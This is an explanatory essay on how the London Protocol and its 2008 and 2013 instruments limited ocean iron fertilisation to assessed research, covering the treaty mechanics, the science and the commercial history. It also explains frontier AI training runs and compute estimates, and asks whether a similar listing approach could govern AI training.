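# The London Protocol's research-only rule for ocean fertilisation, and whether a similar rule could govern frontier AI training

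## What are the London Protocol, ocean fertilisation and a frontier AI training run?

The London Protocol is a 1996 treaty on the dumping of waste at sea. States wrote it to modernise, and eventually replace, the 1972 London Convention, and the parties to both treaties now meet jointly at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Since 2007 those meetings have also dealt with ocean fertilisation, which is any human activity intended mainly to stimulate primary productivity (the growth of plankton) in the oceans. The best-known method is to spread iron from a ship so that plankton take up carbon dioxide. In 2008 the parties agreed that they should not allow ocean fertilisation unless it is legitimate scientific research. A 2013 amendment would make that agreement legally binding, but by late 2025 too few states had accepted it for it to take effect.

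A similar rule for AI would have to apply to training runs, the computations that produce or substantially change models. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and training one can use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

### The two dumping treaties

The older treaty, the *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, has been in force since 1975. Its article III defines dumping as deliberately disposing of waste or other material at sea from a ship, aircraft, platform or other built structure, as when a barge tips sewage overboard. The definition also covers deliberately disposing of the ships and structures themselves. It excludes ordinary discharges from running a ship and waste from seabed mining.

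The Convention divides the materials that might be dumped into three groups. Parties must ban the dumping of anything listed in annex I, which includes mercury, cadmium, crude oil, persistent plastics, radioactive waste and anything made for chemical or biological warfare. Materials listed in annex II need a special permit, which an authority grants case by case. Everything else needs only a general permit, so a government can still permit the dumping of a harmful substance if the parties haven't listed it in annex I.

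The Protocol, in force since 2006, turned this around. Its text, which appears in the IEA Database Project's *London Dumping Protocol* (1996), an online collection of environmental treaties, obliges parties to prohibit the dumping of any wastes or other matter except those on a short list in annex 1. In 1996 that list had seven entries:

- dredged material
- sewage sludge
- fish waste
- vessels and platforms
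- inert, inorganic geological material
- organic material of natural origin
- bulky items, mainly of iron, steel or concrete, from places such as small islands that have no other practicable way to get rid of them

Lawyers call this a reverse list, which names what is allowed and prohibits everything else. Dumping a new substance is banned by default, and anyone who wants to dump it has to persuade the parties to add it to the list. They agreed to an addition in 2006, when they amended the Protocol to allow carbon dioxide to be stored beneath the seabed, according to the IMO's overview page *Marine geoengineering*.

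A place on the list only allows someone to apply for a permit to dump the waste. Annex 2 sets out the assessment that follows, which starts with an audit of whether the waste needs to be produced at all and then compares dumping with re-use, recycling, treatment and disposal on land. The authority must refuse a permit if the applicant could re-use, recycle or treat the waste without undue risk or disproportionate cost, or if the waste is too poorly described for anyone to assess its likely effects. The assessment should lead to an "impact hypothesis", a concise statement of the expected consequences. The authority uses this statement to approve or reject the application, and monitors later test it against what happened. They check both whether the operator kept to the permit and whether the assumptions behind the permit were right.

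These rules rest on the precautionary approach in article 3. Parties must take preventive measures when they have reason to think that a substance entering the sea is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive proof of a causal link. This lowers the standard of proof considerably, but parties still need a reason to think harm is likely, not merely possible.

Under both treaties, permits are issued by national authorities rather than an international body. Each party's authority decides on matter loaded in that country's territory, and on matter loaded in a non-party's territory onto ships that fly the party's flag. The authority also keeps records and monitors the sea, and the government reports to the IMO. A party must enforce the rules on its own ships and aircraft, on those that load in its territory, and on those it believes to be dumping in waters where it has jurisdiction. The Protocol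 does not apply to warships and other vessels with sovereign immunity, although their governments are supposed to make them act consistently with it. Nor does it apply on the high seas to a ship that loads in a non-party country and flies that country's flag.

Fewer states have joined the Protocol than the Convention, according to the IMO's history, *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*. The Protocol supersedes the Convention between states that belong to both, but a state that belongs only to the Convention remains under the older system of named bans.

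For ocean fertilisation, the most important exclusion from both treaties' definition of dumping is the "placement of matter for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", provided that the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims. Without this exclusion, anyone laying a cable or mooring a research instrument would be dumping it. Spreading iron to feed plankton also has a purpose other than disposal, so the reverse list, though strict about waste, does not automatically prohibit it. Whether the treaties prohibit it depends on whether it is contrary to their aims. That depends largely on whether it harms the sea, and the science is unsettled. The parties eventually responded with the 2013 amendment, which works by listing, that is, by naming the activity in an annex so that a specific rule applies to it.

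### How iron fertilisation should work

Phytoplankton are microscopic, mostly single-celled organisms that drift in the sunlit top layer of the ocean and live by photosynthesis. They need light, carbon dioxide and nutrients. In some regions, especially the Southern Ocean around Antarctica, the water has plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but so little iron that few phytoplankton grow. Oceanographers call these regions "high-nutrient, low-chlorophyll" waters. Adding a small amount of iron there can make phytoplankton grow much more.

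The proposal runs as follows:

1. A ship spreads iron, usually in dissolved form, over a patch of iron-poor water.
2. Phytoplankton multiply into a bloom over days or weeks. Diatoms, a group with glassy shells, tend to do especially well.
3. As they grow, they turn carbon dioxide dissolved in the water into organic matter. The surface water is now short of carbon dioxide and absorbs more from the air.
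4. Part of the organic matter sinks, as dead cells, clumps and the droppings of the animals that ate the bloom.
5. Carbon that sinks deep enough stays away from the atmosphere until the circulation of the ocean brings the water back up.

Steps three to five happen naturally throughout the ocean and together make up the biological carbon pump, which fertilisation would speed up locally. The US National Academies' *A Research Strategy for Ocean-based Carbon Dioxide Removal and Sequestration* (2022) puts the possible storage time at a century or longer, and notes that the sun supplies the energy and that the method needs relatively little iron.

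Blackford, Alemu and colleagues report in *Geoengineering*, a chapter of the United Nations' World Ocean Assessment, that climate scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement need 7 to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide removal a year by 2050, on top of emission cuts. The world now removes about 2 billion, nearly all of it on land. Few methods could plausibly close that gap at low cost, which is most of ocean fertilisation's appeal. In *Phytoplankton Carbon Solutions*, a research plan for the ocean organisation Ocean Visions, Schwaab, Kapsenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the Southern Ocean as the most scalable site in numerous models and studies, but warn that those models often ignore real-world conditions. They also discuss a second, much less studied version for subtropical waters that are poor in nitrogen. Adding iron there might favour plankton that can make their own usable nitrogen,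 which would in turn feed larger blooms.

### How much carbon stays down, and what else changes

Scientists carried out twelve iron experiments at sea between 1993 and 2007, and the iron did stimulate phytoplankton growth. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, UNESCO's ocean science body, noted in its *Report on the IMO London Convention Scientific Group Meeting on Ocean Fertilization* (2008) that this growth did not necessarily lead to more long-term carbon storage. Animals and bacteria consume much of a bloom near the surface and breathe the carbon back out. Blackford and colleagues report that researchers have not generally observed an increase in the carbon that reaches the deep ocean.

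Blackford and colleagues' account seems to conflict with the National Academies' *New report assesses the feasibility, cost and potential impacts* (2021), a release announcing the research strategy, which expressed medium to high confidence that nutrient fertilisation would be effective and scalable, with medium environmental risk and low cost to scale up. They can both be right, because the Academies were rating a prospect, while Blackford and colleagues were describing measurements from experiments that were badly suited to settle the matter. Those experiments fertilised patches tens of kilometres across, and currents stirred in unfertilised water. This dilution strongly influenced the results, so the panel of scientists that advised the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission called estimates of stored carbon extrapolated from them very uncertain. In *The case for ocean iron fertilization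 field trials*, Buesseler, Bianchi and Yoon (2026) go further and argue that the past experiments never assessed how well or how durably the method removes carbon. If so, the blooms and the failure to see carbon sinking are both weak evidence about whether the method works.

Even in a good experiment, it would be hard to measure how much extra carbon is stored because of the iron, since nobody can directly observe how much the same water would have stored without it. The carbon also has to stay down for decades in water that keeps moving. Schwaab and colleagues conclude that such long-term effects will be hard to show at a large scale from field observations alone, and that models are also needed. Current models disagree on how much carbon the method could remove.

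A bloom also uses up nitrogen and phosphorus that currents would otherwise have carried to other waters, so plankton there may go short, a side effect researchers call nutrient robbing. It could cancel part of the carbon gain and cause harm far from the ship. Blackford and colleagues cite a possible fall in the total mass of living things in tropical waters, with consequences for fisheries. A country could lose fish because of an operation in the Southern Ocean that it had no part in and might never hear about.

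Large-scale fertilisation could also reduce oxygen in the ocean's interior, because bacteria consume oxygen as they break down sinking organic matter. The process may produce other greenhouse gases, which would further reduce the benefit. The IMO also lists harmful algal blooms among the risks, and in 2010 Greenpeace International gave the treaties' scientific advisers a paper on toxic diatom blooms after iron enrichment.

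It is hard to say how large an operation must be before these effects matter. The panel advising the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission refused to set a threshold by area. It pointed out that fertilising a single square kilometre over a coral reef could do damage, while fertilising many thousands of square kilometres of open ocean might be benign. For scale, a circle 200 kilometres across covers less than one ten-thousandth of the ocean. The effects also depend on the season, the duration, and the amount and kind of nutrient.

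The National Academies updated their assessment of marine carbon removal in September 2026 and found the field more active but far from settled. *New Report* (2026), on Columbia University's news site State of the Planet, describes new trials at sea, many more modelling studies and private companies that have begun to sell carbon credits. Galen McKinley, an oceanographer on the committee, said of marine methods in general that the case for removal at scale "has to be built on evidence we do not yet have". Environmental News Network's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal is Advancing, But Questions Remain About Viability* lists the detailed revisions, which cover governance and a technique other than fertilisation, adding alkaline material to seawater. The Academies' full chapter on nutrient fertilisation is still the one in the 2022 assessment.

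Better evidence on iron fertilisation will probably have to come from bigger experiments. Schwaab and colleagues report a strong consensus among experts that large field trials are an essential step, and Buesseler and colleagues want the next ones to cover about 1,000 square kilometres and last longer than three to six months. In September 2026 a new international coalition set out shared principles for such work, emphasising openness and common standards (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research*, 2026). A complete ban would leave the main questions unanswered, but the larger trials that could answer them could also do more harm. One response is a research exemption, a rule that lets an otherwise prohibited activity go ahead for scientific purposes.

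### What happens in a training run

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful.

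Most of the model's general knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, and often images and other data, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, chemistry and the rules of programming languages without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text.

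A model that has only been pretrained continues documents but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software. A grader, which may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether the software now works, scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. This later stage once used a small share of the total computation. In recent frontier models it uses a much larger share and produces much of their skill at long tasks, so a definition of "training run" that stopped at pretraining would miss much of what makes them capable.

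A training run produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy. Whoever holds the file can copy it and, with enough chips, can run the model without repeating the training, or train it further for a small fraction of the original cost. The weights last as long as someone keeps them, whereas an iron patch in the ocean disperses within weeks or months. Most of the harm that people fear from a training run would come afterwards, from what the model does or what people do with it, but some could come during training and testing, when the model can already act on other computers.

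The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them. A common estimate needs only two quantities, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. To process one token, the network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again, another 4. The total for pretraining is therefore roughly

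C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. The estimate gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modern AI chip can perform around 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 10,000 such chips would need about seventeen days. The largest runs have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, well over ten times as much. (FLOP in this sense is a total. Chip makers often quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse.)

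Many models use only part of their weights for any one token, and for these models N in the formula should count only that part. Reinforcement learning adds the compute used to generate all the attempts, including those that teach the model little, at about 2 FLOP per weight in use for each token generated. Two people counting honestly could reach different totals for the same run if they include different things.

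FLOP is still attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. Some laws already use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. But FLOP measures only the computation used, and better data or a better algorithm can yield a more capable model from the same amount. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a model will predict text, but they are much less able to foresee which dangerous things it will be able to do.

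Could states name frontier AI training runs in a treaty annex, prohibit them by default and permit some as research? The parties to the London treaties have agreed to permit some additions of iron to the sea as research.

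## How was ocean fertilisation limited to research in 2008?

The parties made this agreement on 31 October 2008, in resolution LC-LP.1. They were reacting mainly to companies' plans. In early 2007 Planktos, a small Californian firm, announced that it would fertilise a large patch of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. It meant to sell carbon credits, which let a buyer count carbon dioxide removed elsewhere against its own emissions. Greenpeace had raised ocean fertilisation with the treaties' scientific advisers in 1999, but according to the IMO the advisers' report that year did not mention it.

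### Selling carbon from the sea

Businesses took an interest in iron fertilisation almost as soon as oceanographers did. Strong, Cullen and Chisholm, scientists who support small experiments but oppose fertilisation as a climate measure, recount the commercial history in *Ocean Fertilization* (2009). In the 1990s Michael Markels, a former engineering executive, planned to fertilise the sea to grow more fish. He reportedly leased 800,000 square miles of ocean from the Marshall Islands but never used it. By 2001 he had turned to storing carbon, and he and the oceanographer Richard Barber proposed a 5,000-square-mile demonstration. They quoted a price of $2 per ton of carbon dioxide stored, including verification and profit. None of the experiments they cited had shown carbon sinking out of an iron-fed bloom.

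Russ George, the founder of Planktos, had already tried the idea in 2002, when he spread iron-bearing paint pigment along a 50-kilometre line east of Hawaii from the singer Neil Young's yacht. He called it "really more of a business experiment". The 2007 plan was for six cruises over two years, each spreading up to 100 tonnes of iron across 10,000 square kilometres (Freestone and Rayfuse, 2008, *Ocean iron fertilization and international law*). The largest patches that scientists had fertilised by then covered 225 square kilometres.

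The credits would have had few official buyers. Freestone and Rayfuse explain that the rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, accepted tree planting but not ocean fertilisation, and that the European Union's trading scheme accepted no carbon-absorbing projects of any kind. That left the voluntary market, where companies and individuals bought credits by choice and no regulator checked whether the carbon had been absorbed.

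The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would not let Planktos proceed under a US flag. Planktos apparently replied that it would not use a US-flagged ship, although its vessel, the *Weatherbird II*, was registered in the United States. A foreign flag would have worked if the ship had loaded the iron in a country outside the dumping treaties, but not if it had loaded in a US port, because the treaties also make a party responsible for what ships load in its ports.

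Nobody had to settle the point. Planktos's ship sailed in late 2007, but Spain refused to let it into the Canary Islands and the company's investors pulled out. Early in 2008 Planktos suspended operations, though no binding rule on ocean fertilisation had forced it to. It blamed a lack of money and a "disinformation campaign" by its opponents.

Climos, the main company left, was harder to dismiss. Its founder, Dan Whaley, hired Margaret Leinen, an oceanographer who had been a senior official at the US National Science Foundation. Climos published a code of conduct, promised to work with independent scientists and wanted to fertilise patches of up to 200 by 200 kilometres. It hoped to run a first trial by the end of 2009 and to start selling credits soon afterwards. Its proposal looked much like research, but the company also expected to make money from it. Anyone writing a rule that allowed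 research and stopped commerce would have to decide how to treat such a project.

### The statement of concern

The first official response came in June 2007, when the Scientific Groups, which advise the parties to the two dumping treaties, met in Santiago de Compostela. They had papers on the Planktos plan from the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation union IUCN. The advisers issued a "statement of concern", which is included in the UN Environment Programme's compilation *Ocean Fertilization* (2008). They concluded that too little was known about the effectiveness and environmental effects of iron fertilisation to justify large-scale operations, and that these could harm both the sea and human health. They recommended that governments evaluate any such operation carefully to make sure it was not contrary to the treaties' aims. The legal question was also whether an operation was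 contrary to those aims, because the exclusion for placement depends on them.

The parties endorsed the statement that November. They agreed that their treaties covered ocean fertilisation and urged states to use "the utmost caution" over large-scale proposals, which they considered unjustified for the time being. Each state would still judge proposals case by case. As Freestone and Rayfuse point out, nobody defined "large-scale". The term clearly included operations the size of the Planktos plan, but a company planning to fertilise a smaller patch could argue that the warning did not apply to it.

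### The biodiversity decision and its coastal limit

The next step came under a different treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 agreement on conserving species and ecosystems that nearly every state except the United States has joined. Its parties met in Bonn in May 2008. *Oceans*, a review of that year's negotiations by Morgera, Caddell and colleagues (2009), reports that some parties called for a moratorium on ocean fertilisation, and that high-level talks ended in agreement on a "precautionary approach".

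In decision IX/16, set out in *Biodiversity and climate change*, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity ask governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, including an assessment of the risks, and a "global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism". They exempted only "small scale scientific research studies within coastal waters". These studies must be needed to gather specific data, be thoroughly assessed beforehand and remain under strict control, and nobody may use them to generate or sell carbon offsets or for any other commercial purpose.

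Two weeks later, the panel of scientists advising the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission objected. Its five members, chaired by Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution and writing in a personal capacity, called the coastal limit "new, arbitrary, and counterproductive". The most useful experiments had taken place in the open ocean, where a shortage of iron or another micronutrient most often limits plankton growth. An iron experiment close to shore would usually test the method where nobody expects it to work. The panel also defended fertilising larger patches, and pointed out that the risk assessment required under the decision depended on knowledge that only further experiments could supply.

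Other specialists agreed about the exemption for coastal waters. Strong and colleagues write that most people saw the words "coastal waters" as an aberration, and the law review article *A Navigational System for Uncharted Waters* (Eick, 2010) calls the exemption "essentially useless".

In an October 2008 message to an online discussion group, *UN General Assembly moving to constrain research on OIF*, Whaley (2008) complained that the parties to the biodiversity convention had acted with "little or no advance policy work or input from the scientific community". Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had opposed Planktos, defended the decision the same night. He wrote that the convention's own scientific advisers had discussed fertilisation at meetings in Paris and Rome and had drafted wording for a moratorium. He added that delegates had also heard from indigenous peoples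 and fishing communities, many of whom could not get into the London talks. He also complained that Whaley had left out the ban on commercial use, which he said was there because companies might "skimp on the science" to please investors.

Thomas had the stronger argument about procedure, and his worry about commercial motives was reasonable. Caldeira also favoured allowing legitimate experiments and barring any that led to the sale of credits, and said his panel had nearly recommended this but failed to agree. But Thomas gave no scientific reason for keeping experiments near the coast, and there may not be one. Coastal waters contain coral reefs and most fisheries, so they are not obviously a safer place to add nutrients.

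A better defence of the coastal limit would have been that it kept experiments where some government could stop them. A coastal state can enforce its dumping laws in its own waters, but on the high seas enforcement falls mainly to the country whose flag the ship flies, and that country may have joined neither dumping treaty. The limit would still have ruled out nearly all the experiments worth doing.

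### The reasoning in resolution LC-LP.1

When the parties to the dumping treaties met in London at the end of October, they had UNEP's compilation, which included the biodiversity decision and the panel's objection to it. They also had to decide whether spreading iron counted as dumping.

Freestone and Rayfuse had set out the argument a few months earlier. Iron is plainly "matter", and putting it in the sea is "placement". The ship leaves the iron there for good, but for a purpose other than mere disposal. That leaves the proviso that placement must not be contrary to the treaties' aims. The treaties exist to prevent pollution that harms marine life, human health or other uses of the sea, and nobody could rule out that fertilisation would cause such harm. The two lawyers concluded that fertilisation was, at first sight, contrary to those aims, and that its proponents had to show otherwise.

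The scientific advisers had been more hesitant when they met in Guayaquil in May 2008. They said fertilisation may be contrary to the Protocol's aims if it is likely to harm living resources and ecosystems. They also found too little evidence to tell whether it posed a significant risk, so a legal answer that depended on proof of harm would have taken years.

The parties got round this by agreeing on one. Their reasoning in LC-LP.1 goes as follows:

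1. Ocean fertilisation falls within the scope of both treaties.
2. Legitimate scientific research counts as placement for a purpose other than mere disposal, under article 1.4.2.2 of the Protocol and the matching words of the Convention. It therefore escapes the definition of dumping, provided it is not contrary to the treaties' aims.
3. To find out whether a proposal meets that proviso, governments should assess each one individually, using an assessment framework that the Scientific Groups would write.
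4. Legitimate scientific research means those proposals that governments have assessed under the framework and found acceptable. This is paragraph 7.
5. Given the present state of knowledge, all other ocean fertilisation should be considered contrary to the treaties' aims. It does not currently qualify for any exclusion from the definition of dumping, and parties should not allow it.

Neither a university nor a company selling carbon credits is trying to get rid of iron, so both would pass the "other than mere disposal" test. The parties distinguished them through the proviso about the treaties' aims. They let a research proposal show that it was compatible with those aims, but treated all other fertilisation as incompatible without assessing it.

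Paragraph 7 then makes the distinction depend entirely on the procedure. Suppose two ships spread the same amount of iron over neighbouring patches in the same week, but a government has assessed and accepted only one of the voyages. That voyage is legitimate research and the other is contrary to the aims of the treaties, even if everyone aboard the second ship is a scientist and the plankton respond in the same way to both. The parties did not try to define science in the resolution, and "legitimate scientific research" means only an activity that has been assessed and accepted.

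This spared the parties an argument about what counts as research, which they probably could not have settled in a week. It also meant that the rule could only be as strict as the framework and the national officials applying it. The framework did not yet exist in October 2008, and the parties adopted it two years later, in the IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2* (2010). Until then, on a literal reading of the rule, no proposal could qualify as legitimate research, because the required assessment had not been written. In the meantime, the parties urged governments to use the utmost caution and the best guidance available. The German government had to do so within three months, when LOHAFEX, an Indo-German iron experiment, set out for the Southern Ocean.

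The last step is also weak, because dumping means deliberate *disposal*, and spreading iron does not become disposal merely because the placement exclusion does not cover it. Freestone and Rayfuse had suggested closing this gap by regarding the operator as disposing of carbon dioxide, with plankton as the means. The parties did not adopt that theory or any other, and treated whatever fell outside the exclusion as dumping.

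If ocean fertilisation is dumping, the Protocol's reverse list prohibits it unless someone can argue that the fertiliser is one of the permitted materials, such as inert geological matter. Under the older Convention, a government could still issue a permit for it, because iron is not a banned substance. For states that belonged only to the Convention, the agreement that they "should not" allow commercial fertilisation was therefore stricter than the treaty. These states included the United States, where both Planktos and Climos were based.

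### Two different exemptions

Within six months, two groups of states with many of the same members had each exempted research from a general restriction on ocean fertilisation, but they defined the exemption quite differently.

| | Decision IX/16, May 2008 | Resolution LC-LP.1, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Coastal waters only | No limit |
| Size | "Small scale", undefined | No limit |
| Commercial use | Barred, including the sale of carbon offsets | Not addressed |
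| Test | Need for specific data, prior assessment of impacts, strict control | Found acceptable under the assessment framework |

The absence of a size limit in LC-LP.1 is easy to defend, though it looks lax. The commission's experts had refused to set any threshold by area. They gave 200 by 200 kilometres only as a useful size for an experiment, although Strong and colleagues report that they proposed it as the line between small and large. It would have been a strange ceiling, because it allows 40,000 square kilometres, four times the area of each patch in the Planktos plan that had caused the alarm. A limit low enough to stop Planktos would also have stopped the larger experiments that oceanographers were asking for.

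The resolution's failure to address commercial research is harder to justify. Australia had proposed an amendment to the Protocol that would allow only non-commercial research and limit its impact, while Vanuatu warned of "catastrophic" consequences from large experiments. The parties put off the amendment for further discussion. The resolution itself would not have stopped Climos from selling credits from a well-designed experiment that passed the assessment. Working groups left the question open again in February 2009, and the parties addressed it only in the 2010 framework.

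### Why "moratorium" is a loose word

The biodiversity decision, IX/16, soon became widely known as a "UN moratorium" on commercial fertilisation, and people often use the word for the London resolution, LC-LP.1, too. A moratorium is normally a mandatory halt. In decision IX/16, however, the parties "request" one another and "urge" other governments to act, which is the language of recommendation. Its section on ocean fertilisation does not use the word "moratorium", although some delegations had wanted one. Morgera and colleagues describe LC-LP.1 as non-binding as well. Its key verb is "should", and at the same meeting the parties agreed to go on considering "a potential legally binding resolution or an amendment", which suggests they did not think LC-LP.1 was binding. Both texts also allow some fertilisation.

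The London resolution has legal weight that the biodiversity decision mostly lacks. Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules for reading treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between its parties about what it means. "Contrary to the aims" is a vague phrase, and in LC-LP.1 the parties agreed how to apply it to one activity. The Protocol's ban on dumping is binding, so if a court accepted the parties' reading, a Protocol state that allowed a company to fertilise the sea for profit would be breaking the Protocol itself, whatever the status of the resolution. In decision IX/16, the parties made a request rather than interpreting a binding rule, and a government that ignores it mainly risks its reputation.

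The interpretation's legal weight is open to argument. The UN International Law Commission's commentary requires that the parties be aware of a common interpretation and accept it, and calls for agreement in substance. LC-LP.1 seems to fit, since the parties named the articles they were applying and said how those articles applied. But in February 2009 a working group listed eight options for regulating fertilisation, including an "interpretative resolution" as a separate option from a simple resolution that would build on LC-LP.1. This suggests that some governments did not think they had yet produced a formal interpretation. LC-LP.1 also includes qualifications such as "given the present state of knowledge", so a state could argue that better evidence had superseded it. A court need only take the parties' interpretation into account, and could still decide that a small, harmless commercial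 trial was not contrary to the treaties' aims.

Even a firm interpretation binds only the treaty's parties, and the Protocol had only thirty-six at the end of 2008. Freestone and Rayfuse had warned that a company could incorporate, register its ship and load its iron in countries that had joined neither dumping treaty.

Governments have nevertheless continued to support both texts. The UN General Assembly welcomed them in December 2008, although Whaley had tried to prevent it from endorsing the biodiversity decision. When the parties to the Protocol adopted their amendment in 2013, they reaffirmed that LC-LP.1 and the 2010 resolution "continue to apply for all Contracting Parties" until the amendment enters into force, according to the text published by the IMO. The biodiversity parties reaffirmed their own decision in 2024, in a passage quoted by the ETC Group (2024). In the same year, the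 Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering (2024), which drafts legal texts for the London parties, was working on a sentence to confirm that the resolutions apply to every party to the Convention and still apply to parties to the Protocol. The sentence was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not yet agreed.

The London parties already had a binding ban on dumping that contained a vague phrase, so they could bring a new activity under the ban by agreeing on what the phrase meant. States that wanted a similar rule for AI training could not do the same, because no treaty prohibits AI training in general terms. They would have to negotiate that prohibition first.

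## How does the 2013 amendment list an activity, and why is it not in force?

On 18 October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted resolution LP.4(8), an amendment that would specifically prohibit ocean fertilisation other than research. It would add a definition, two annexes and an article 6bis to the Protocol (*bis*, Latin for "twice", marks an article inserted after article 6). The amendment says the parties "shall not" allow such fertilisation, whereas in 2008 they had agreed that they "should not".

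The amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and even then it will bind only those that have. By the autumn of 2025, nine of the required 37 parties had accepted it.

### What the clauses do

The amendment, in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), begins with a new paragraph 5bis in article 1 that defines marine geoengineering as "a deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes" that has the potential for harmful effects, especially widespread, long-lasting or severe ones. Countering climate change is only an example of a purpose, so the definition also covers fertilising the sea to grow more fish, as Markels planned in the 1990s. The harm need only be possible, whereas the precautionary approach applies when harm is likely. The definition limits what the parties can put in annex 4 but doesn't itself prohibit anything.

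Under article 6bis, paragraph 1, parties must not allow anyone to place matter into the sea from a ship, aircraft, platform or other structure at sea for a geoengineering activity listed in annex 4, unless the annex entry allows a permit for that activity or a subcategory of it. The paragraph does not mention research, so the parties could ban one listed technique outright and allow permits for commercial use of another.

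Annex 4 has a single entry, for ocean fertilisation, in three parts:

1. The definition of ocean fertilisation depends on a "principal intention" to stimulate plankton growth, and leaves out conventional aquaculture, mariculture (farming in the sea) and artificial reefs.
2. Parties must not permit any ocean fertilisation except the kind described in part 3.
3. An authority may consider a permit only for an activity that has been assessed as legitimate scientific research.

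The words "principal intention" could make the entry too narrow. Olivine is a mineral that can be ground up and added to seawater to make it more alkaline, but it also contains iron and might feed plankton. Someone who spreads it to change the water's chemistry is not mainly trying to grow plankton, so the entry would probably not apply even if a bloom followed.

Paragraph 2 of article 6bis requires each party to adopt laws or administrative rules to ensure that its permits comply with annex 5. An authority may issue a permit only after an assessment has found that the activity will cause as little pollution as practicable and is not contrary to the Protocol's aims. Annex 5 is a general framework for assessing every activity in annex 4. One of its criteria for research restricts economic gain. The parties can also write a specific framework for one activity, and a government that follows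 it counts as complying with annex 5. IEAGHG's *Geoengineering in the London Convention 2013* (2013) reported after the meeting that the existing 2010 framework for ocean fertilisation continued to apply.

Paragraph 3 reads in full: "Article 4 does not apply to activities listed in annex 4." Article 4 contains the Protocol's ban on dumping and its reverse list of permitted wastes. Under the amendment, article 6bis prohibits the placement directly, so an authority no longer has to decide whether a listed activity is dumping. This fixes the weakest step in the 2008 reasoning, in which the parties treated spreading iron as dumping although nobody was disposing of anything. An operator also can't argue that its fertiliser is one of the wastes on the reverse list and apply for an ordinary dumping permit, and a scientist with a research permit isn't subject to the dumping ban for the same voyage.

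### A list of prohibitions in a treaty built on permissions

Unlike the Protocol's ban on dumping, the ban in article 6bis covers only activities the parties have listed. The treaties use three lists, and the effect of leaving something off depends on the list.

| List | If something is on it | If something is not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, annex I | Parties must ban its dumping | Parties may permit its dumping |
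| Protocol, annex 1 | Parties may permit its dumping after an assessment | Parties must ban its dumping |
| Protocol, annex 4 (not in force) | Parties must ban its placement, unless the entry allows a permit | Article 6bis does not apply |

Annex 4 is closer to the old Convention's list of banned substances than to the reverse list that was supposed to replace it, though people often describe it the other way round. On its overview page, the IMO calls annex 4 a "positive list" of permitted methods and adds that only those proven safe may proceed. The Oxford international lawyer Redgwell (2025), in *Technological Change and the Law of the Sea*, also calls it "reverse listing". These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the text, because deleting ocean fertilisation from annex 4 would remove the ban in article 6bis, whereas deleting it from a list of permitted methods would ban it.

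A technique that isn't in annex 4 can still be unlawful, because article 4 continues to apply to it. Suppose a company wants to spread an alkaline powder from a ship so that the sea absorbs more carbon dioxide. Its government would have to decide whether placing the powder in the sea is contrary to the Protocol's aims, the same vague question that governments faced about iron in 2007.

A company that wants to sink seaweed or crop waste might be able to apply for an ordinary dumping permit, because the reverse list includes "organic material of natural origin". If the parties listed the technique in annex 4, paragraph 3 of article 6bis would remove that option.

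Article 6bis covers a listed technique only if the operator uses a ship, aircraft or structure at sea. It wouldn't cover a company that released its alkaline material through a pipe from the shore, though this might change the seawater in the same way as a release from a ship.

Naming techniques lets an operator look up whether the special ban applies. The definition of marine geoengineering is so broad that a ban on everything within it would start arguments about many ordinary projects. For example, people could dispute whether replanting a kelp forest is a deliberate manipulation of natural processes and whether it could do harm. The drawback of a list is that every new technique is outside the ban until the parties agree to add it. States drafting a list of AI training runs would face the same choice between a list and a broad definition, and new training methods appear more often than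 new ways of altering the sea.

### How the parties add an entry

How long a technique stays outside depends largely on which of two amendment procedures the parties have to use.

Article 21 governs changes to the Protocol's articles. A proposed amendment must circulate for at least six months, and two-thirds of the parties present and voting must then adopt it. It takes effect sixty days after two-thirds of *all* the parties have deposited formal acceptances, and only for parties that have accepted it. Any other party can join later by depositing an acceptance.

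Article 22 governs changes to the annexes. The notice period and the vote are the same as under article 21, but the change then binds each party 100 days after adoption unless that party declares in time that it can't accept it. Under this rule, which lawyers call tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing is bound, unlike under article 21.

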